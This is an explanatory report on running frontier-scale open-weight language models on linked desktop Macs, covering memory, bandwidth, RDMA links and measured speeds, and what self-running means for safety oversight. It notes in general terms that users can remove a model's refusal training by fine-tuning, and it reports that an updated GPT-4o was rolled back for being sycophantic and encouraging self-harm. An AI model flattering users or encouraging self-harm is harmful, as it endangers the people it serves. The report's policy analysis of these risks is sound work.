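# Running very large open-weight AI models on linked desktop computers: speed, cost and the consequences for safety

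## Open weights, and what running a model yourself involves

On 15 October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight large language model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whatever the licence says. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and models of that size normally run on racks of specialised chips in a data centre. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that the model can run on two Mac Studios, which are desktop computers made by Apple.

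AI companies do much of their work to prevent misuse on their own servers, where they log and filter requests and close accounts. These measures don't apply to a model that someone runs on their own computers. How much this matters depends on how fast the computers are and what they cost, and on the harder questions of who would use such models for harm and whether anyone could notice.

### What the download contains

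A language model is a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that combines them with the input text. The numbers are called parameters or weights, which mean the same thing here. The developer sets them through training, which involves running the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting each number slightly until the model predicts the text well. Training is the expensive part, and the developer has already paid for it by the time the weights go online.

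The model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that in English average a little less than a word. It generates one token, adds it to the text so far, and then generates the next. Anyone with the weights and some free software can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

A release usually includes software tools as well as the weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the tools that accompany Muse Spark Open, the open-weight form of a model called Muse Spark 1.2. Some make the model run faster on graphics chips, and others support fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further so that it behaves differently. Meta's licence has limited commercial terms and lets many developers use the model for free. The definition above ignores the licence because it has no effect on what the file will do once somebody has it.

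Copies of the weights also spread. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of popular models, put its own version on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The page for Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* includes a one-line command that downloads the model and starts a private chat server. If Meta deleted its own files, that copy and an unknown number of others would still exist.

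Muse Spark Open is frontier-scale, which here means only that it is similar in size to the largest open-weight models, with several hundred billion parameters or more. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

### How a model this large fits on a desk

Memory is the first obstacle. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, Muse Spark Open's parameters alone take up more than 1.6 terabytes, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). The technology news site Verdict reported Meta's figure for a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, as over 55 gigabytes at full precision, which is more memory than any consumer graphics card offers.

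Quantization shrinks the file by storing each parameter with fewer bits. The 4-bit format that Apple used allows only sixteen values per parameter, with a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, and it reduces Muse Spark Open to about 493 gigabytes. This rounding can reduce the model's quality, though often only slightly, so a test score from the full-precision model may not apply to the 4-bit version whose speed is quoted next to it.

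The second obstacle is the computation that each token requires. A traditional "dense" model uses every parameter to produce every token. Muse Spark Open is a mixture of experts, in which a small part of the network selects a few of many specialised blocks to process each token. The parameters used for any one token are called the active parameters. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion of them, about 5% of its total. Apple also tested Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters. Muse Spark Open is more than six times as large but uses about a third as many parameters per token.

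A mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token but not the memory needed to hold the model. The next token may need quite different experts, so all 816 billion parameters have to stay in memory. Running the model therefore requires a great deal of reasonably fast memory.

The Mac Studio fits that description. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own small, fast memory, while the main processor has a larger, slower one. Apple's chips have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the graphics unit share. The largest Mac Studio has 512 gigabytes of it. This design suits 800-billion-parameter models well, although Apple did not invent it for them.

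### Reading, writing and the need for a second machine

A model answers in two stages, and they strain different parts of the computer.

During prefill, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the machine can process many of them together and use each parameter it fetches from memory for a whole batch. The speed of prefill therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate. The user sees prefill as the pause before the first word appears. The pause is short for a brief question but can be long when an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) has to read a large body of code.

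In the decode stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every token, the machine must fetch the active parameters from memory again, and it does little arithmetic with each one. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the chip, is therefore the main limit on writing speed. Apple's comparison of its last two generations of Mac Studio fits this explanation. Faster calculating hardware shortened the initial wait by a factor of up to 4.6, while writing speed, which depends on bandwidth, rose by a factor of only 1.6.

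The 4-bit model takes up 493 gigabytes, but it doesn't fit on a 512-gigabyte machine because the operating system and the model's intermediate results also need memory. Those results include a record of the conversation that grows with every token. Apple concluded that the model needs more than one Mac.

There are two common ways to divide a model between machines. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, the successive steps of its calculation. With two machines, the first runs the first half of the layers and passes its result to the second, which runs the rest. This is easy to program, but when the model is handling only one conversation, each machine sits idle while the other works. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines, so they all work at the same time. However, they have to exchange partial results at each layer, many times for every token, so even a small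 delay in the link adds up.

Ordinary networking is slow for this purpose because every message passes through layers of system software at both ends. Remote direct memory access, or RDMA, skips most of that software and lets one machine read or write another's memory with very little delay. Apple's version runs over Thunderbolt 5, the same kind of port that connects fast external drives. According to *TN3205*, Apple's technical note for developers, the Thunderbolt controller copies incoming data straight to an address that the receiving program has set aside. Apple's version supports only sending and receiving, so both machines have to take part in each transfer, and neither can read or write the other's memory on its own.

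The physical setup is simple. Two Macs need one cable, and four need six so that each connects directly to every other. The owner restarts each machine in recovery mode and types one command to turn the feature on. Apple's free machine-learning software, MLX, is designed to work with the link. Apple reported that four machines using tensor parallelism ran Muse Spark Open at more than 36 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

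### Hosted and self-run use

Most people who use AI use a hosted model, which they reach through a company's servers. The company can store each prompt, check it with a filter, have the model answer or decline, and check the answer before returning it. The company also knows which account sent the request and can close that account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists user monitoring and content filters among the main safeguards that developers apply during use, but notes that some misuse is hard to detect and some attacks get past the filters. Even so, hosting a model gives the company a chance to detect misuse.

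When people run a model on hardware they control, no provider sees their prompts. Apple (2026) advertised this when it announced the new Mac Studio, promising massive models on the device "with complete privacy". Both a law firm with confidential files and someone planning a crime have good reason to want that privacy.

The remaining safeguard is the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests, which its developer instils through training. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be open. But this tendency is stored in the weights, which the user can change. Changing them so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests is called safeguard removal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily disable filters shipped alongside an open-weight model.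 They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removal onerous.

A developer can withdraw a faulty hosted model more reliably than an open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it would have had no reliable way to stop them from running or sharing copies they had already downloaded.

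An open-weight model can be used without running it yourself, but people often miss this distinction when they argue about open models. Meta's announcement lists seven companies and services, including Groq and Together AI, through which customers can use a hosted copy of Muse Spark Open without owning any special hardware.

| | Closed model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | Self-run model |
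|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompt? | The developer | The hosting company | The user alone |
| Who can refuse? | The developer, through filters and training | The hosting company, through filters; the developer, through training | The developer, through training, until the user removes it |
| Who can switch it off? | The developer, for everyone | The hosting company, for its own customers | The user alone |

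The lack of an overseer also has benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says open-weight models distribute power, reduce single points of failure and make safety research easier, but warns that some might enable acute misuse even with safeguards in place. As an example of the research benefit, Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

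### From December 2025 to October 2026

Apple demonstrated the fast link to journalists shortly before releasing it. Engadget's *You can turn a cluster of Macs into an AI supercomputer* describes seeing four Mac Studios load and run Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on less than 500 watts. People had built clusters of Macs before, but connecting them through a hub could limit the speed to 10 gigabits per second, while the new feature allowed up to 80. *AI Cluster*, from the German technology site heise, puts the price of the four machines at almost 47,000 euros.

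The link reached the public in December 2025 with macOS 26.2, as AppleInsider reported in *New Edge Light and Urgent Reminders come to macOS Tahoe*. Within days, Geerling (2025) had tested it independently on machines lent by Apple. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, he valued the stack at just under $40,000 and said he could not justify spending that much.

Apple announced the current Mac Studio on 25 August 2026. Its top chip, the M5 Ultra, moves data from memory at 1.2 terabytes per second, about 50% faster than its predecessor. Shipping began on 22 September, except for the 512-gigabyte version, which Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra* listed for late October. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and Apple published a matching update to MLX the same day.

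On release day, the public could not yet buy the pair of machines in Meta's announcement. Apple revealed the price of the 512-gigabyte model, $22,299, only on 28 October, with delivery in late November to early December (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). Until then, anyone outside the two companies who wanted to check the claim on that exact hardware presumably had to borrow the machines.

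Meta called Muse Spark Open the first model "in its class" to run on a desktop with two of these machines. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because the larger Kimi K2 Thinking had run on four Macs almost a year earlier, and two of the previous Mac Studios could have as much memory as two of the new ones, up to 512 gigabytes each. The 2026 machines were mainly faster, and a large American developer had tuned its model for them.

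### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle whether any of this changes the risk of serious harm. Calculations from memory size and bandwidth give a maximum speed, but real systems fall short of it by varying amounts. Each benchmark measures one set-up running one model with one prompt length, and the vendor has often run the test itself. Comparisons of test scores over time give the capability lag, which is the time between an ability first appearing in the best models and appearing in models of a given kind, such as those that can run on desktop computers.

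Laboratory tests measure potential harm more directly. Researchers can remove a model's safeguards and see what it will do, or measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other means they have. Decisions about releasing a model usually depend more on marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Marginal risk is harder to measure because those tools and models keep changing.

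None of these tests measures how many people misuse such models. Download counts, modified copies and criminal forums offer some clues. Incident reports can prove that a particular incident occurred, but often not which model was involved or where it ran. Running a model yourself leaves no central log, so a low count of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Laws establish who has which duties, but not whether those duties can be enforced against someone running a model at home. Expert forecasts are opinions, sometimes well-informed, and are most useful on questions that nobody has yet found a way to measure.

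## What memory, bandwidth and links allow in theory

Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on what linked desktop computers can do, using only the size of the model, the speed of the memory, and the delay and capacity of the cables. The calculation also helps show which part is the bottleneck, and so what a faster chip or a better cable would change.

### Memory

The memory that a model's parameters need is

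> bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For Muse Spark Open at 16 bits, that is 816 billion × 2 bytes, or 1,632 gigabytes. At 4 bits the formula gives 408 gigabytes, but Apple puts its 4-bit version at about 493, an average of about 4.8 bits per parameter. Most "4-bit" files are larger than 4 bits per parameter would make them. In NVFP4, the format Apple used, each group of sixteen parameters shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits and the total to 459 gigabytes. The remaining 34 gigabytes probably come from parts of the model that stayed at higher precision because rounding would damage them most.

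A 512-gigabyte machine could hold 493 gigabytes with 19 to spare, but that probably exceeds the maximum macOS recommends for the graphics unit, which is well below the total. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of nine programs for running models on Macs, lists this maximum as about 52 gigabytes on one 64-gigabyte machine and 48 on an older one. If the proportion is similar on the largest Mac Studio, the recommended maximum there is roughly 385 to 415 gigabytes. macOS doesn't enforce it, but running short of memory can slow a model down. In one *SiliconBench* test on a 32-gigabyte machine, handling three prompts at once took 2.5 times as long as handling them in turn, because macOS had started compressing memory that the model was using. No error message appeared. On a 64-gigabyte machine, there was almost no slowdown.

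The model also needs memory for its record of the conversation, called the key-value cache. The cache's size depends heavily on the model's design. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, in 61 layers. The model stores 576 numbers per layer for each token, so at two bytes per number the cache grows by about 70 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 0.6 gigabytes, and one of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports, takes up 9 gigabytes. These figures are low because DeepSeek compresses the cache. Storing the full data for all 128 attention heads (parallel units that relate each token to earlier ones) would take 4 megabytes per token, and the longest conversation would then need more memory than the 4-bit model itself.

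Linked machines can hold larger models because their memory adds up. Apple's *Run local agentic AI on the Mac using MLX* (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, whose weights need over 800 gigabytes. Two of the largest Mac Studios could hold it, and four would leave plenty of memory for long conversations.

### The ceiling on writing speed

Because memory bandwidth limits decode, a second formula gives the maximum writing speed:

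> tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Muse Spark Open is a mixture of experts, so a machine running it reads only the 42 billion active parameters for each token, or about 25 gigabytes at 4.8 bits per parameter. The M5 Ultra's bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second would allow about 47 tokens per second on one machine if the model fitted in memory. Four machines that each read a quarter of the active parameters at the same time would allow about 190. Mistral Medium 3.5 is dense, so at 8 bits a machine has to read all 128 gigabytes for every token, which limits one machine to about 9 tokens per second.

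The 25-gigabyte figure may be too low, because it assumes that the active parameters have the same average precision as the whole file. Developers tend to leave some parts that every token uses, such as attention, at 16 bits. In the worst case, all of the higher-precision parameters are 16-bit and active for every token. Each token then needs about 58 gigabytes, and the ceilings drop to 21 tokens per second for one machine and 83 for four.

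The number of active parameters may be a poor guide to speed when a model overflows memory. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared a small mixture of experts, with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, against dense models of similar active size. On an Apple laptop, it ran about 10% slower than a dense model with 1 billion parameters, which is no worse than the formula predicts, since it had 30% more to read. On a small Nvidia board, where it filled all 8 gigabytes of memory and spilled into compressed storage, it ran 31% slower than the same dense model and was also slower than one with 1.5 billion parameters. They conclude that speed on hardware of this kind depends on total parameters, not active ones. However, the laptop is the better guide to a Mac Studio cluster because it had memory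 to spare.

One technique, speculative decoding, can exceed the ceiling. A small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, so reading the parameters once can produce more than one token. DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in component that predicts one extra token, and DeepSeek-AI suggests using this component for speculative decoding. The gain is likely to be smaller for a mixture of experts than for a dense model, because each predicted token may need different experts, all of which the machine has to read.

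### Why only one way of dividing the model makes it faster

If two machines each hold half of Muse Spark Open's layers, as in pipeline parallelism, the first machine reads its 12.7 gigabytes of active parameters for each token in 10.6 milliseconds and passes on the result. The second machine then takes another 10.6 milliseconds, for a total of about 21 milliseconds per token. That is 47 tokens per second, the same ceiling as for one machine with enough memory. Four machines would have the same ceiling, because each stage would take half as long but there would be twice as many stages.

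A pipeline can raise total output when several conversations run at once, because the second machine can work on one while the first works on another, but it doesn't give any single user faster answers.

Tensor parallelism shortens the wait for each token. Two machines reading at the same time would take 10.6 milliseconds per token, which doubles the ceiling to about 95 tokens per second.

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and most of the work is multiplying this list by large tables of parameters. Each layer has an attention block followed by a block of experts (or, in the first three layers, an ordinary dense block). When four machines share the model, each takes 32 of the 128 attention heads and a quarter of every expert. At the end of each block, every machine has a full-length list, but the numbers in it are only partial sums. Twice per layer, the machines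 must send these lists to each other and add them up before the next block can start.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on two Mac minis, using a model small enough to fit on one. Tensor parallelism over RDMA generated text 1.28 to 1.37 times as fast as a single machine, while a pipeline over ordinary networking was 16% to 20% slower than a single machine. The test changed the link and the software along with the method, so it can't isolate the effect of each. Two of the researchers also work at EXO Labs, which makes the fastest program in that comparison.

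### What the link's delay costs

DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers need 122 exchanges per token. Each message contains 7,168 two-byte numbers, about 14 kilobytes in total, and crosses the cable in 6 microseconds (millionths of a second) even at 20 gigabits per second. The fixed delay that every message incurs, whatever its size, matters more than this transfer time.

RDMA over Thunderbolt reduces that delay by keeping the operating system out of the exchange. According to Apple's technical note, a program first registers a block of memory with the Thunderbolt controller, which can't access memory outside the registered blocks. The receiving program posts a request that gives the address for the next message, and the sending program posts a matching request. The controller holds the data until the receiver is ready, then sends it in 4-kilobyte frames. Each program repeatedly checks a queue until the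 transfer shows as complete.

Software has to confirm delivery and handle routing. The hardware doesn't acknowledge messages, so a completed "send" doesn't guarantee that the data arrived intact. It also can't route data through one Mac to reach another.

Published figures for the delay vary. Apple's developer session *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* explains why low delay matters but gives no number in microseconds. Geerling reported a drop from 300 microseconds to under 50. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of 21.3 microseconds between two M3 Ultra Mac Studios with Apple's software, compared with 210.9 over the machines' built-in Ethernet. It puts the minimum delay for small messages at roughly 10 microseconds.

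Hellas' blog post *Bonus Round I* describes a link between a MacBook and a Linux computer running a home-made driver. A round trip took about 10 microseconds for small messages but about 60, or 30 each way, for 16-kilobyte messages, which are close to the size that matters here. Two Macs running Apple's own software would presumably do better. A delay of 20 to 30 microseconds therefore seems a safer assumption than 10.

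The table applies these delays to DeepSeek-V3 at 4.5 bits per parameter on four M5 Ultra machines. Reading the parameters takes 4.3 milliseconds per token, and the link delay adds to that.

| Delay per exchange | Basis | Link delay per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 µs | Geerling, without RDMA | 37 ms | 24 |
| 211 µs | Huang and colleagues, Ethernet | 26 ms | 33 |
| 50 µs | Geerling, upper bound with RDMA | 6.1 ms | 96 |
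| 21 µs | Huang and colleagues, RDMA | 2.6 ms | 144 |
| 10 µs | Huang and colleagues, floor for small messages | 1.2 ms | 180 |

At this precision the model is 377 gigabytes, so it could run on one 512-gigabyte machine, at up to 58 tokens per second. Four linked machines would be slower than one if the delay per exchange were more than about 107 microseconds. Ethernet's delay is longer than that and RDMA's is shorter, which is why a change in Apple's software mattered so much for hardware that people already owned.

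### Mesh, ring and the number of machines

The calculation above assumes that each exchange involves one delay. That holds only in a mesh, where every machine has a direct cable to every other. In a ring, each machine connects only to its two neighbours, and data for the others must pass through them. The usual method for adding partial sums around a ring of N machines takes 2 × (N − 1) steps, so four machines need six steps, and each step adds a delay.

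Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that four Macs ran Kimi K2 at 5 tokens per second over an ordinary connection and 25 with RDMA, a saving of 160 milliseconds per token. By the simple formula, cutting the delay from 300 microseconds to 50 should save only about 30 milliseconds, because Kimi K2 has the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3. Apple's older method over ordinary networking, which uses a ring, may explain the difference. If the slow test used a ring, each of the 122 exchanges would take six steps of 211 microseconds, for a total of 154 milliseconds, which is close to the reported saving.

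A mesh of N machines needs N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 cables, so adding a fifth machine raises the number from six to ten. A central switch would reduce the cabling, but Geerling found no Thunderbolt 5 switches on the market. Apple's technical note shows five machines in a ring, but its diagrams are for computers with three Thunderbolt ports, too few for a mesh of five. Huang and colleagues count six ports on a Mac Studio, which would be enough for a mesh of seven.

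In December 2025, Geerling could cross-connect only four machines, though he thought this might not be a hard limit. Tensor parallelism also usually needs a number of machines that divides the model's attention heads evenly. DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads can be split this way across two, four or eight machines, but not five.

Adding machines also brings diminishing returns, because each one shortens the reading time but the link delay stays the same at best. With a delay of 21 microseconds, going from four machines to eight would raise DeepSeek-V3's ceiling from 144 to about 210 tokens per second, and it could never exceed 385, however many machines were added.

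Spare ports allow a second or third cable between the same two machines. Huang and colleagues found that this speeds up large transfers but not messages of 8 to 16 kilobytes, because splitting such a small message between cables takes more time than it saves. On a cluster with mesh wiring, Apple's communication software, JACCL, uses the direct cables when delay matters most and sends large transfers around a ring.

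### Where the rest of the time goes

Apple measured just over 36 tokens per second for Muse Spark Open on four machines, about a fifth of the 190 that bandwidth alone would allow. At the measured speed, each token takes 28 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes 5 milliseconds of that, or 12 under the least favourable assumption about their numerical precision. If the model needs about as many exchanges between machines as DeepSeek-V3, the link adds around 3 milliseconds. That leaves 13 to 20 milliseconds unexplained.

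Handing work between chips is a likely cause of the gap. In Apple's system the graphics unit does the computation while the main processor handles communication, so the two must synchronise at every exchange and again once the data has arrived. In a developer session, Apple describes a setting that speeds up this step as "critical" for distributed tasks. If synchronising added 100 microseconds to each exchange, the total would be 12 milliseconds per token. The 100-microsecond figure is only an illustration, but it shows how easily small delays could account for the gap.

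Small pieces of work are also inefficient. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 is 2,048 numbers wide internally, so when four machines split an expert, each handles a strip of 512. Memory reaches its advertised speed on long, steady reads, and is unlikely to sustain that speed over a series of short tasks, each with its own start-up delay. Choosing the experts seems to matter less. Alfarizy and colleagues found that this step took under 9% of the computing time in the expert blocks on the Nvidia board.

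Software quality makes a large difference even on a single machine. Zhang and colleagues measured 49 tokens per second on one Mac mini with Apple's MLX software and 67 with EXO's, using the same model and a short prompt. Adding a second machine cut EXO's time per token from 15.0 milliseconds to 11.5. A perfect split would have cut it to 7.5.

These overheads slow a mixture of experts proportionally more than a dense model, because a mixture of experts spends less time reading memory for each token. In its developer session, Apple ran the dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 on four M3 Ultra machines and got nearly three times the speed of one. At 16 bits, that model reads 54 gigabytes per token, about twice as much as Muse Spark Open, despite having a thirtieth of the parameters. Each machine therefore spends longer reading between exchanges, and the pauses take up a smaller share of the total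 time.

Averages can also hide occasional long delays. In one direction of the Hellas link, some messages took tens of milliseconds, apparently because the Mac's receiving side had entered a low-power state. One such delay can last as long as generating a whole token. Two Macs running Apple's own software may not have this problem.

### Long prompts

During prefill the machines process thousands of tokens together, so bandwidth becomes a greater constraint than delay. With an 8,192-token prompt, each exchange in DeepSeek-V3 carries 8,192 × 14 kilobytes, or 117 megabytes. If the whole prompt goes through in one pass, there are still 122 exchanges. Their fixed delays add up to a few milliseconds, too little to notice, but each machine has to send 14.3 gigabytes to each of the others.

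This transfer takes 1.4 seconds at Thunderbolt 5's nominal 80 gigabits per second. Geerling put the real-world speed at 50 to 60 gigabits per second, at which it would take about 2 seconds. Huang and colleagues measured only about 20 gigabits per second per cable over RDMA, or 5.7 seconds for this prompt. When four machines also added up the results, the effective rate fell to 5.6 gigabits per second, hardly better than Ethernet, and the transfer would take 20 seconds. Their rewritten version, which used two cables per pair of machines and several processor threads, roughly doubled that rate. They tested M3 Ultra machines with an early version of Apple's software, and newer versions may be faster.

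How much these times matter depends on how long the computation takes. Reading a prompt takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 600 trillion operations for 8,192 tokens, not counting the work of comparing tokens with each other. An M3 Ultra performs about 26 trillion operations per second, so one machine would take 23 seconds and four would take about 6. The M5 Ultra processes prompts up to 4.6 times as fast, which could cut the computing time on four machines to a little over a second.

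On the older machines, prefill computation takes about as long as sending the data over a 20-gigabit link. On the newer ones, the transfer takes several times as long as the computation, so faster chips would do little to speed up prefill unless the software made better use of the cables. The transfer and computation can partly overlap, because the machines can send data for one part of a prompt while they process another.

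Splitting a prompt between machines can speed up reading. Zhang and colleagues' two Mac minis read short prompts about twice as fast as one, and 4,096-token prompts 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, though with a much smaller model and only two machines. A pipeline sends far less data over the link, because data crosses only where one machine's layers end and the next one's begin. Passing on the data for the entire 8,192-token prompt once takes 0.05 seconds at 20 gigabits per second. If the software feeds the prompt through in pieces, all of the machines can work at the same time, so a pipeline can speed up reading for a single user even though it can't speed up writing.

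### Reading on one machine and writing on another

Since prefill needs computing speed and decode needs memory bandwidth, each can run on a different machine. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes a demonstration by EXO Labs that paired an M3 Ultra Mac Studio with a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reported that the demonstration used two Sparks. The Spark can perform 100 trillion operations per second, about four times as many as the Mac, but its memory moves 273 gigabytes per second, compared with the Mac's 819.

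The Spark processes the prompt, builds the key-value cache and sends it to the Mac, which generates the answer. The Spark can send the cache for the first layers over ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet while it is still working on the later ones. EXO reported a 2.8-fold speed-up with an 8,192-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters.

By these formulas, the prompt needs about 130 trillion operations, which take 1.3 seconds on the Spark and 5 seconds on the Mac. Sending the cache of about 1.1 gigabytes over the network takes 0.9 seconds, but most of that can happen while the Spark is still processing the prompt. The Mac can then write at most 51 tokens per second at 16 bits, with or without the Spark. The two machines together are therefore 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone when the answer is only about 40 tokens long. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the gain is less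 than 20%. The arrangement suits agents, which read a great deal and often write little.

Using Sparks to read the prompt and Macs to generate the answer is hard to extend to frontier-scale models. The Sparks have to pass the prompt through every layer, so they need to hold the whole model, as the Macs do. Each Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory, so four have 512. Muse Spark Open takes up 493 gigabytes, which would leave only 19 free, the same problem as with a single Mac Studio. The owner would therefore need at least five Sparks in addition to the Macs.

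This duplication is practical in data centres. DeepSeek-AI runs the two stages of DeepSeek-V3 on separate groups of chips, with at least 32 graphics processors for prefill and 320 for decode. Those chips serve many users at once, so each time they read an expert's parameters, they produce tokens for a batch of conversations. A desktop cluster with a single user produces only one token from the same reading.

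## Speeds measured on linked desktop machines

Four linked Mac Studios have run models of 671 billion to a trillion parameters at about 25 to 37 tokens per second. People read at roughly five or six tokens per second, so the extra speed matters mainly for agents, which can work without anyone reading along.

Two results from other hardware offer a comparison. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* reports 11.67 tokens per second for a 30-billion-parameter model on one of Nvidia's small desktop computers. *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist's home server that runs the much larger Chinese model Kimi K3 at 3.11 tokens per second.

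The table gives writing speeds in tokens per second for one conversation at a time. Geerling's results are taken from AppleInsider, which doesn't give prompt lengths or precision. The precision shown for DeepSeek V3.1 is the highest that would fit on one 512-gigabyte machine.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Precision and prompt | One machine | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geerling | M3 Ultra Macs, RDMA | Qwen3, 235 billion | – | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
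| Geerling | M3 Ultra Macs, no RDMA | Qwen3, 235 billion | – | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| Geerling | M3 Ultra Macs, RDMA | DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion | 6-bit at most | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Geerling | M3 Ultra Macs, RDMA | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4-bit | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |
| Geerling | M3 Ultra Macs, no RDMA | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4-bit | too large | 18.5 | – |
| Creative Strategies | M3 Ultra Macs, RDMA | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4-bit | too large | – | about 25 |
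| Apple | M5 Ultra Macs, RDMA | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | 4-bit, 8,192 tokens | too large | 18 to 31 (estimate, explained below) | over 36 |
| Classmethod | Nvidia DGX Spark | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | 4-bit | 11.67 | – | – |
| Downing | Home server with Optane memory | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | – | 3.11 | – | – |

### Geerling's four Macs

Geerling used four machines with the M3 Ultra chip, two with 512 gigabytes of memory and two with 256. He ran the models with two free programs: EXO, which uses RDMA, and llama.cpp, which does not. On a single machine, llama.cpp was slightly faster. Going from one machine to four raised EXO's speed on Qwen3 by 64% and lowered llama.cpp's by 25%.

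The programs also divide the model differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RDMA. Geerling explains that llama.cpp spreads the layers across machines, so it has the disadvantages of a pipeline as well as a slower link. He was surprised that llama.cpp sped up slightly when running DeepSeek V3.1 on two machines, and had no firm explanation.

Apple's new RDMA link made clusters faster, but the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking was already usable over an older connection with the right software. On two machines without RDMA, llama.cpp generated 18.5 tokens per second, only 14% slower than EXO. Creative Strategies reported only 5 tokens per second without RDMA, probably because the software still split every layer between machines.

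Going from two machines to four increased speed by only 17% for DeepSeek V3.1, 22% for Qwen3 and 31% for Kimi K2 Thinking, even with RDMA. If all four machines had 512 gigabytes of memory, each could run its own copy of DeepSeek V3.1, and they would produce 84 tokens per second in total, compared with 32.5 from the linked cluster. Linking makes most sense when the model is too big for one machine or when a single answer has to arrive quickly.

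Later, in June 2026, Apple and the software company LM Studio ran Kimi K2.6, a newer trillion-parameter model, on a cluster of the same total size made up of four Mac Studios, according to 金融界's *LM Studio与苹果合作，成功用四台Mac Studio运行万亿参数Kimi K2.6大模型* (2026). The article cites about 28 tokens per second from earlier tests by developers. This is so close to Geerling's 28.3 for the older Kimi model that it may be his measurement, attributed to the wrong model. The demonstrators also used the cluster remotely from a cheap laptop and an iPhone over an encrypted connection.

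### Apple's tests of Muse Spark Open

Apple tested Muse Spark Open on the newer M5 Ultra machines, using a pipeline across two machines and tensor parallelism across both two and four. The four-machine setup reached 36.73 tokens per second with an 8,192-token prompt, according to *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), an article on KMUG, a Korean site about Apple products.

The two-machine set-up matters more, because it is the one Meta advertised. If going from two machines to four doubled the speed, two would generate about 18 tokens per second. If it increased the speed only as much as in Geerling's tests, two would generate 28 to 31. KMUG describes the improvement from two machines to four as large, which suggests a speed towards the lower end of this range. At any of these speeds, two machines would generate text faster than people read.

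The new machines improved on the old ones by less than their memory bandwidth would suggest. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters and DeepSeek V3.1 has 37 billion. After accounting for this difference, Apple's cluster processed about 28% more active parameters per second than Geerling's, with 47% more bandwidth. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and software.

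Apple also measured the wait for the first token with prompts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens. It included the longer prompt because coding agents often need to read that much. The number of active parameters sets a minimum wait for Muse Spark Open. If an M5 Ultra calculates 4.6 times as fast as an M3 Ultra, the most favourable ratio Apple found, four M5 Ultra machines need at least 1.4 seconds of computation for the shorter prompt and 11 seconds for the longer one. Two machines need twice as long. Sending data between the machines takes additional time, possibly several times as long as the computation.

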